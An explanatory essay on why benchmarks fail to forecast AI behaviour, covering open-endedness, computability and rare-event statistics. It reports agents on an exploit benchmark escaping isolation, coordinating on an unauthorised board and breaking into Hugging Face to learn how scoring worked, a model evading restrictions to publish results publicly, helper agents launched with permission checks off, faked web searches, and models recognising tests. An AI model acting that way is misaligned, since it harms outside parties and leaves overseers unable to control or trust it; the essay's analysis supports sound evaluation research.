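Tests usually measure one system working alone or a team that the tester has set up. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. The test was supposed to produce a success rate for each model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

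OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolation and began to cooperate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

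The agents were trying to pass their tests, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents with more computation for reasoning were also more likely to take part in the discussions, so the extra computation that brings out a model's ability also changed its behavior.

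Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents were wrong about the program, because OpenAI's version did not check for cheating. The attack did not improve their scores, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have seen no sign of it.

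Both organisations found that the group achieved more than its members could have separately. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for others. To see how much sharing can matter, suppose a goal requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group has all three is above 99.99%.

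These numbers are invented, and real agents from the same model tend to fail in the same places, which makes sharing less useful. The Hugging Face agents also got in one another's way and repeated work. Still, a forecaster who knew only the success rate of one agent could have predicted almost nothing about what the group could do. The forecaster would also have needed to know how many agents there were and whether they could communicate, and OpenAI believed that they couldn't.

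It is unclear how often similar incidents would happen elsewhere. OpenAI attributes this one to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. The reduction is substantial, but it was reported by the company whose systems failed, and the test was built around one known incident.

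The outside investigation also had limits. Staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Mistakes by the agents could change the counts, but they wouldn't cast much doubt on the main events, which OpenAI confirms.

### Behaviour too rare for a test

Tests can also miss rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves independently with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, and the expected number of cases is n × p. At a rate of one in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing no cases, while 100 million conversations with the public would produce about 100.

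| Rate of the behaviour | Chance that 10,000 trials show none | Expected cases in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 100 |

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", a behaviour that surfaced in use and first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The researchers measured about 35 cases per 100,000 responses in use of the later GPT-5.4. At that rate, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would include no cases about 70% of the time, while 100 million responses would include about 35,000.

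Some behaviours are rarer and more worrying. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety filters and faulty permission controls. Very occasionally, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task rather than a separate aim of the model. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 1,000 outputs would include none of them about 90% of the time.

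The arithmetic assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they rarely are. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in an unusual situation that arises in one conversation in 100,000, so the overall rate is one in a million. A tester who thinks of that situation will probably see the misbehaviour within a few dozen trials, while one who never includes it can run a billion trials without seeing it. Statistical methods can estimate some rates that are too low to observe directly, but they don't solve the problem of tests that leave out the relevant situation.

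Long tasks by themselves create new situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. A user told it to post its results only to an internal channel. Instead, it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and published the results on a public website, following the instructions for the benchmark it was working on. Earlier models had given up on that step. The tests OpenAI ran before allowing internal use had not captured failures like this one. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests, but concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

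### Tests that models recognise

A test may also mislead because the model can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99 to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked does not show that the model acts on that knowledge. But in tests of whether it would scheme, the model mentioned being evaluated in 27% of its reasoning records, compared with 0.018% in real use, and the graders judged that this awareness sometimes affected its decisions. Good behaviour on these tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which means deliberately doing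 badly on a task. This evidence is reassuring because it comes from actual work, though monitoring could miss a model that hid its intentions well.

### What a better curve could have caught

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores needed only better labels. A forecaster could have drawn a separate trend line for each harness, and OpenAI's July results gave an early idea of how far apart the lines might be. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for future models. Forecasters can treat reasoning effort similarly by plotting scores against both effort and training computation, although Astra's irregular results show that they would need measurements at many effort settings.

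Forecasters could not have included chain-of-thought prompting in a curve before anyone had tried it, but they could have left room for some unknown improvement. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If a new technique typically improves a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, the buffer should cover about one to two years of growth in computation at the recent rate. This allows for improvements of that size, whatever the technique, but it doesn't work for techniques that make an entirely new kind of task possible.

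Running more trials helps testers find rare behaviours only if the trials include the situations that provoke them. Running a test that a model can recognise as a test a million times would measure its behaviour in that test very precisely, but not its behaviour elsewhere. The tester would have to examine how the test differs from real use before fitting any curve.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case in which forecasters needed to ask a different question, namely what many agents could do if they found a way to communicate. OpenAI had some of the evidence. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the importance of that sighting. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run behind the main model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised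 communication had risen sharply as training went on. The company could have plotted that rise before the attack, but it relied on hindsight to build the tools that revealed it.

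## Does an unbounded range of behaviours defeat prediction?

OpenAI's remark that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour could be a comment on how hard it is to design tests. Some researchers suspect a deeper problem, which is that the things an advanced AI system might do have no end. Put at its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. An advanced AI system keeps producing kinds of behaviour that nobody could have listed beforehand.
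2. A fixed benchmark contains only tasks that somebody listed beforehand.
3. The benchmark therefore covers a shrinking share of what the system does.
4. Results on the listed tasks are no guide to anything outside the list.
5. A fixed benchmark therefore can't forecast what the system will be able to do.

Statement 2 is true by definition. The rest depends on what "unbounded" means, how fast new kinds of behaviour appear, and what the forecaster wants to know.

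### Three meanings of "unbounded"

An eight-digit pocket calculator can add 10^16 different pairs of numbers, and one with an endless display could add infinitely many. Nobody has tried more than a tiny fraction of these sums, yet everyone can predict the answers because one rule produces them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens each. Whether we can predict its behaviour depends on how regular that behaviour is from one prompt to the next, not on the number of prompts alone. Its behaviour is much less regular than a calculator's.

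A system may also be unbounded because it never stops changing. A savings account with a fixed interest rate grows forever, but its balance in any future year is easy to calculate. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, discuss a system that is harder to predict, two planets orbiting a sun. Newton's laws fix the planets' paths completely, but small measurement errors grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. Astronomers still know what *can* happen, because each planet will always have some position and some speed.

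The argument needs a stronger sense of "unbounded", in which nobody can list the possibilities in advance. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes three kinds of change distinguished by Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation is change that an existing model of the system already allows for, like a new sequence of moves in chess. Innovation changes the model, as a new chess piece would. Transformation changes the concepts from which people build such models. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that a system with fixed rules can follow many paths while staying within a predefined space.

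Every machine has a finite range of behaviours, but this is a weak reply to the argument that an unbounded range defeats prediction. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) points out that every physical system is finite, so endless novelty, if it exists at all, would have to come from outside any single system. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" because there are so many possible organisms that new ones keep appearing over geological time. Someone forecasting AI for 2030 only needs to know whether new kinds of behaviour will run out before then, and nothing suggests that they will.

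### A definition that depends on the observer

The most widely used formal definition comes from Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or successive versions of an AI agent. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's average error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

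Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Under the novelty condition, an observer who stops learning at time t will always find some later artifact harder to predict than the ones before it. If the learnability condition also holds, a longer history always makes the same artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and nothing becomes harder to predict after that. A television that keeps switching between unrelated random channels fails the learnability condition, since earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs ever better aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for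 a mouse, which can't learn from the designs. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them.

Three invented error formulas that all satisfy both conditions show that the definition implies little about forecasting. The table compares an observer who stopped learning after ten artifacts with one who has seen every artifact up to the one being predicted.

| Error formula | Stopped at 10, predicting no. 100 | Stopped at 10, predicting no. 1,000 | Up to date, predicting no. 100 | Up to date, predicting no. 1,000 |
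|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t/T | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| T − t | 90 | 990 | 1 | 1 |
| T − t/2 | 95 | 995 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

The observer who stopped learning gets worse in every row, but under the first formula the error never exceeds 1. The up-to-date observer improves in the first row, stays level in the second and gets worse in the third. These results all fit the definition, because learnability compares two predictions of the *same* artifact and doesn't guarantee that the next artifact will be easier to predict than the last.

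Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call open-ended AI "intrinsically unpredictable" and want dedicated safety research before anyone deploys it widely. They derive the claim from the novelty condition, which holds that whatever an observer knows at time t, there will be later artifacts to which the observer gives a lower probability. That is correct for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed, but it doesn't follow that an observer who keeps learning will fail. In the first row of the table, such an observer keeps improving.

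A fixed benchmark doesn't include kinds of task that appeared after it was made. A forecaster who adds each new model's score to the old chart therefore learns more about the listed tasks but nothing about the newer kinds.

### Which AI systems count as open-ended

The first of three examples from Hughes and colleagues is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. It fits if its successive strategies count as the artifacts. Experts found its moves surprising and improved by studying them, but the program kept finding new strategies that beat even players who had learned from its earlier ones.

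AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, gradually learned to handle tasks it had never practised. POET pairs simulated agents with obstacle courses that change a little at a time. A course's features can therefore be predicted well from the courses it descended from, although surprising new courses still appear.

These systems are open-ended only up to a point. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of one month. POET will level off once its agents can cross every terrain that its settings allow. In all three cases, the rules of Go or the settings of a simulator defined the space of possibilities in advance. A system can therefore be open-ended for a human observer without producing anything outside a predefined space, whereas the first premise of the argument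 requires it to produce something outside that space.

Models trained on a fixed collection of data don't count as open-ended for any observer able to model that collection. Such an observer could learn the same patterns the model learned, and the model's outputs would then stop becoming more surprising. But no person can model a large share of the internet, so a language model may look open-ended to people for a long time. Hughes and colleagues compare this to reading ever harder Wikipedia articles until one's memory is full.

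They also concede that the exclusion is weaker when developers retrain a model on data from its own use, or when a model builds on material in its context and something outside the model checks the results. Both practices have become common since 2024. Hughes and colleagues expected gains from scaling on passively collected data alone to level off soon. The accelerating fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss during 2026 is some evidence against that, although better methods contributed to the fall as well as scale.

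An open-ended system can also leave some possibilities unexplored. Researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat strong reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. A chart of playing strength would not have shown this weakness.

### Systems that search and rewrite themselves

Some newer systems store what they find and build on it. FunSearch uses a language model to write variations on programs, keeps the good ones and varies them again. It has produced new results in mathematics. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same approach to longer programs and more kinds of problem. For both systems, people supply the program that scores each attempt.

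Other systems change their own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change raised its expected success. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent practical version, tests changes instead of proving that they help. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), a coding agent is told to improve itself, and the improved version does the next round. Since both the task and the test involve coding, a better coder is also better at improving itself, but the gains stay mainly within coding. Later systems, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls "fully open-ended", can also edit their procedure for making improvements.

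That description goes further than the evidence can, because no finite run can show that novelty will never stop. AdA also looked open-ended during its first month. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve meets the definition depends partly on what the observer tries to predict. An observer predicting the score on a fixed coding test will stop being surprised when the score stops rising, but the agent's code might keep surprising people for much longer. Researchers could measure this by giving forecasters different amounts of a system's history and asking them to predict its later versions. Until they do, the safest label is "finitely open-ended, with an unknown horizon".

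Forecasters lose information when testing replaces proof. The Gödel machine's proofs would have guaranteed something about every change it made. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses a fixed test to decide which changes survive, so a rising score on that test is expected and is less informative about the system's other behaviour.

An agent may also keep producing new and learnable behaviour without learning anything that helps it perform better, as Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They propose measuring the least information an agent needs about its surroundings to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching reward levels that require more information, with the average requirement growing in proportion to time.

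Having infinitely many possible actions does not by itself defeat prediction. With 1,000 actions, an agent needs at most ln(1,000), or 6.9, units of information to choose the best one, however long it practises. With infinitely many actions whose values are unrelated to one another, the information it needs on average still grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps, which is 13.8 units after a million steps. This supports the lesson of the pocket calculator for an agent that has to learn.

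### How fast a fixed test goes out of date

If new kinds of behaviour do keep appearing, the harm to a fixed test depends on how quickly they appear. Suppose a test covers all 100 kinds of task that a system can attempt when the test is written, and 20 new kinds appear each month. After a year there are 340 kinds, and the test covers 29% of them. If its makers update it every quarter to include all the kinds that exist by then, it covers 280 of the 340 (82%) just before the fourth update. The last column of the table shows the coverage if the number of kinds grows by 20% a month instead.

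| Test | Share covered after a year, 20 new kinds a month | Share covered after a year, 20% growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| Never renewed | 29% | 11% |
| Renewed every quarter (just before renewal) | 82% | 58% |
| Renewed every month (just before renewal) | 94% | 83% |

The third statement in the argument therefore holds for a test that nobody updates. Updating the test stops the decline under either kind of growth, but someone has to notice the new kinds of task, and the example assumes that someone does.

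Low coverage matters most if scores on the covered tasks don't help predict scores on the others. Suppose a model scores 90% on the covered tasks, and every kind of task counts equally. Its average across all tasks could then be anywhere from 26% to 97% with 29% coverage, compared with 74% to 92% with 82% coverage.

The fourth statement is too strong, because results on the covered tasks usually do reveal something about other tasks, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent showed. Their result is good evidence that ability on one task carries over to similar tasks. But somebody had thought of every test in their study, so it is much weaker evidence about what a model will choose to do in a situation nobody has imagined, such as when it finds a way to exchange messages with a thousand copies of itself.

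### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a purely logical argument that some of the future cannot be predicted. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only come to know later. Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full today would already have made it. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

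The same reasoning applies to AI systems that do research. Nobody can write down today the proof a model will find in 2028. Hughes and colleagues, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, think some safety problems will be unpredictable for this reason, though people may be able to solve them once they arise.

Popper did not think his argument ruled out every prediction about society, and it leaves room for many AI forecasts. Most benchmark questions have answers that somebody already knows, so predicting that a model will answer them involves no new knowledge. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it is. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems without writing GPT-4's solutions, and Todd could give odds on a solution to a Millennium Prize problem without solving one. Popper's argument is about the content of a discovery and leaves open whether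 someone can predict its date or difficulty.

### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers look to mathematics for a limit on prediction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of whether a program produces the Fibonacci numbers.

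*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof as part of a case that nobody can verify whether a general AI system shares human aims. The proof is short enough to adapt here:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can tell whether any program will ever produce a harmful output.
2. Take any program X and any input, and build a new program that first runs X on that input, ignores the result, and then produces a harmful output.
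3. If X stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If X runs for ever, the new program never gets that far and is harmless.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether X stops. Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case, so no such checker exists.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for *every* program. We can still know that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints one word and stops. Engineers already make use of this. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that programming languages restrict how people may write programs so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before a program runs. These restrictions make the languages somewhat less flexible.

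Time limits further reduce the theorem's relevance. A language model with limits on prompt and answer length always stops, so in principle someone could try every prompt. There are too many to try in practice (10^500), but that obstacle is unrelated to Rice's theorem. An agent that writes and runs its own programs for weeks is closer to the case Turing and Rice had in mind. Even then, running an exact copy under the same conditions would show what the agent does in its first 24 hours, although this would require carrying out the behaviour instead of forecasting it.

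It is also unclear whether the theorem covers the traits people worry about. Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody could decide whether a superintelligent machine is safely contained. In a reply, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral are decidable. He doesn't show that they are decidable either, so the question remains open.

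The computability argument's main weakness is that forecasters don't claim certainty. A forecast that a model will misbehave in about one conversation in 10,000 can be accurate and useful even if nobody could ever prove the model is safe.

### Uses that nobody can list

The best argument that there are possibilities nobody can list comes from biology. When physicists predict how something will move, they first describe every state it could be in and then find a law that leads from one state to the next. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists can't take the first step for evolution, because evolution keeps creating new kinds of state.

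Longo and colleagues give the example of the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Water got into some lungs, and a sac containing both air and water happened to be useful for controlling depth. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Similarly, bones from the jaws of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear. Longo and colleagues think nobody could list every such change of use that might happen to human body parts in the next three million years, because nobody can list all future environments or know when the list is complete.

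Kauffman argued in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) that a forecaster needs the full set of possible outcomes to assign probabilities. Without that set, even a statistical forecast seems impossible.

A forecaster can answer part of this by adding "anything else" to the list, so that it covers every possibility. Suppose three of the last ten serious AI incidents were of a kind that nobody had listed. A rough forecast would then give the next incident a 30% chance of being of an unlisted kind. Physicists do something similar when they don't know how many particles a container holds. But Longo and colleagues point out that any extra particle is of a known kind with known properties, whereas "anything else" doesn't specify any properties. The 30% estimate also assumes that unlisted kinds of incident will keep occurring at the same rate.

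Prediction is also easier over a short range. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) uses Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. For example, a forecaster could have ignored swim bladders before there were animals with lungs. The possibilities one step from today's AI systems are far fewer than those ten steps away, although Kauffman doubts that anyone can list even all of the nearest ones.

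*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) applies the idea to AI. It begins with a screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The paper calls the number of these uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can know it in advance, whether or not it is infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. An engine block can drive a car, serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts, but nobody could deduce that it cracks coconuts from knowing that it works as a paperweight.

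They then make the stronger claim that a program can only recombine the properties and relations that its designers gave it, at least implicitly, much as a child recombines LEGO bricks. In their view, living things have needs and can therefore notice that an object would help them, which programs can't do. Jaeger (2023) later restated the contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that organisms, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they make and maintain themselves.

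If that is right, it weakens the argument from unboundedness, which works only if the uses of things are impossible to list and AI systems can find the unlisted ones. Roli and colleagues assert the first condition but deny the second. On their view, new behaviour would have to come from the people who use AI, like the chemists who connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment.

There are reasons to doubt the denial. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could work out how to open a coconut if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A language model trained on much of the internet has learned an enormous number of such facts, so the concession may cover most of what people call inventiveness. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* adds that language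 models have a history of their own in their weights and context, which answers a point about memory but not the one about goals.

A test could partly help. *CreativityBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents can find new uses for objects. The instructions for building it specify six uses of each part of an object, one ordinary and five for emergencies, and the conditions under which each would fail. They exclude uses too rare to matter in practice. A high score would show that a model can find unusual uses already on a list, but not whether it can find one that nobody had listed.

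Forecasters may not need to settle the philosophical question of whether a behaviour is truly new. When OpenAI's agents set up their own message board, it made no practical difference whether they had discovered a new use for the company's systems or recombined known uses in a way nobody expected, because the behaviour was missing from the list of expected behaviours either way.

### Predictable totals with unpredictable contents

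The most important reply to the argument is that many forecasts don't need a list of what will happen, even if nobody can write one. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that the founders of thermodynamics related the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring its particles. A life insurer predicts how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, the trend in Epoch's index gave a good forecast of GPT-6 Astra's score, and using it didn't require knowing what Astra would do.

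Zhu and Van Roy constructed an environment in which such a forecast works even though learning never ends. It can be pictured as an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the agent's reward when turned on. The amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. The agent may turn on any finite number of them and sees only the total, plus noise. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is open-ended under their definition.

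For simplicity, suppose an agent has learned the exact value of 1,000 switches. It will turn on about 159 of them and earn about 83, give or take 8. With 10,000 switches, it will earn about 833, give or take 26. The typical error in forecasting the total falls from 10% to 3%. But for any switch the agent hasn't tried, the forecaster still knows only that it has a 16% chance of being useful.

Zhu and Van Roy also describe a version in which each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the average reward can never exceed 1. This version is also open-ended, so an agent can keep learning even as its success rate approaches 100%, much as an AI system can make progress that a saturated benchmark no longer shows.

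The conclusion that a fixed benchmark can't forecast what a system will be able to do is therefore too strong, but totals are not always predictable. The switches have a predictable total because there are many of them, each contributes a little, and their values are independent. The usual theory of gases relies on a comparable assumption, that over time the particles pass through all the states open to them. Longo and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for life. Even in 10^39 times the lifetime of the universe, nature couldn't produce every possible protein of 200 amino acids, so what exists depends on what happened to come before. AI progress is somewhat similar, because one new training method can raise scores on dozens of tests at once, and errors that share a cause don't average out. Only a record of successful forecasts can show that a particular total is predictable.

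A reliable forecast of a total also doesn't help when a decision depends on what the total includes. Sheth and colleagues give the example of an AI system that produces many scientific discoveries, most of them harmless but a few of which could help someone make a dangerous biological agent. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 discoveries next year, is right to within 3%, and knows that none of the last 1,000 was dangerous. If the true rate were three in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000. The record is therefore compatible with anything from zero to three dangerous discoveries a year, and predicting the total to within 1% instead of 3% would not narrow that range.

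Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety judgement can become outdated. An evaluator may approve a system because the expected harm from its next outputs is below an agreed limit, and later outputs may still exceed that limit. This can happen with any open-ended system, but open-endedness doesn't guarantee it. A program that endlessly invented new, harmless card games would meet both conditions of the definition, novelty and learnability. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, these conditions are not enough to show that a system will drift away from human values.

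The choice of safeguard also depends on what the discoveries are. A company that expects 1,000 discoveries can hire enough people to review them, but it needs to know what they are to decide whether to arrange stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA or warn software makers about a flaw in their code.

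## Forecasting methods that do not need a complete list of behaviours

A forecaster with an incomplete list of behaviours can still estimate how much is missing from it. The standard method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed and Good published in 1953, uses the number of items that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a team reads 1,000 transcripts of a model at work and labels each with the kind of behaviour it shows. Thirty kinds appear in only one transcript each. If the team had left out one transcript at random, there is a 3% chance that it would have been one of those 30, and therefore of a kind that appears nowhere in the other 999. The next transcript is in nearly the same position, so it also has about a 3% chance of showing a new kind. The general formula, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate, is:

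Chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of observations. The formula gives a probability for a list's "anything else" entry without anyone describing what that entry contains. However, it gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a dangerous act, and a team that divides behaviours into finer kinds will get a higher figure.

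Predicting further ahead is harder. In 1956, Good and George Toulmin published a formula for how many new kinds a larger sample will reveal. Suppose that, besides the 30 kinds seen once, the team saw 10 kinds twice, four kinds three times and one kind four times. The formula predicts 23 new kinds in the next 1,000 transcripts (30 − 10 + 4 − 1). For the next 10,000 it gives an impossible −6,700. This happens because the formula greatly magnifies errors in the small counts when the new sample is larger than the old one. Later versions are more stable, but they can't predict indefinitely far from a small sample either.

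Both formulas assume that the new transcripts come from the same source as the old ones, so the estimate applies only to the current model in its current setting. A new model, harness or group of users changes the probabilities, and the team has to start counting again. For example, a thousand transcripts of OpenAI's agents working in isolation would have revealed almost nothing about what 1,200 of them would do with a shared message board.

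### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can name some dangerous behaviours that they have never seen in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast whether such behaviours would appear once a model received far more prompts than anyone had tested.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, a test that tries the prompt once will almost certainly record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the chance that each prompt produces the behaviour, and study how the highest of these chances rises as the number of prompts grows. They use extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their formula amounts to:

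−ln(p) = c × n^(−k)

Here p is the chance of the behaviour on the worst of n prompts, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the others follow from the formula.

| Number of prompts | Chance of the behaviour on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
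| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

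| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the behaviour on the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen level of risk | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour (from 1,000 prompts) | 20 | 320 |

Although the error in that row was a factor of 50, most of the chances were tiny, and the average error was under two percentage points. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. How often a method underestimates matters as much for safety as the size of its errors, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence.

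A second experiment varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The bell curve's error in those cases was 18 points, so the advantage was modest.

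The method needs a named behaviour and test prompts that resemble the ones people will later send. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts change, as they do when attackers adapt to a model's defences. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of prompts. Within those limits, the method can warn a developer that wider use of an existing model will cause problems. If the developer replaces the model, someone has to measure the chances of the behaviour again.

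### Rating what a task demands

Employers more often want to know how well a system will do tasks that nobody has tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called ADeLe that describes tasks by 18 demands they can make. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together. Ten easy sums marked as one question, for example, are harder than one easy sum. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be given, but a profile of its abilities could cover combinations of demands it has not been tested on, as Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to the published paper.

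Written instructions define the levels of demand on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small DeepSeek model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. Its scores differed widely on two benchmarks that both supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which a typical question demands level 2, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that demand level 4 or 5 on some scales.

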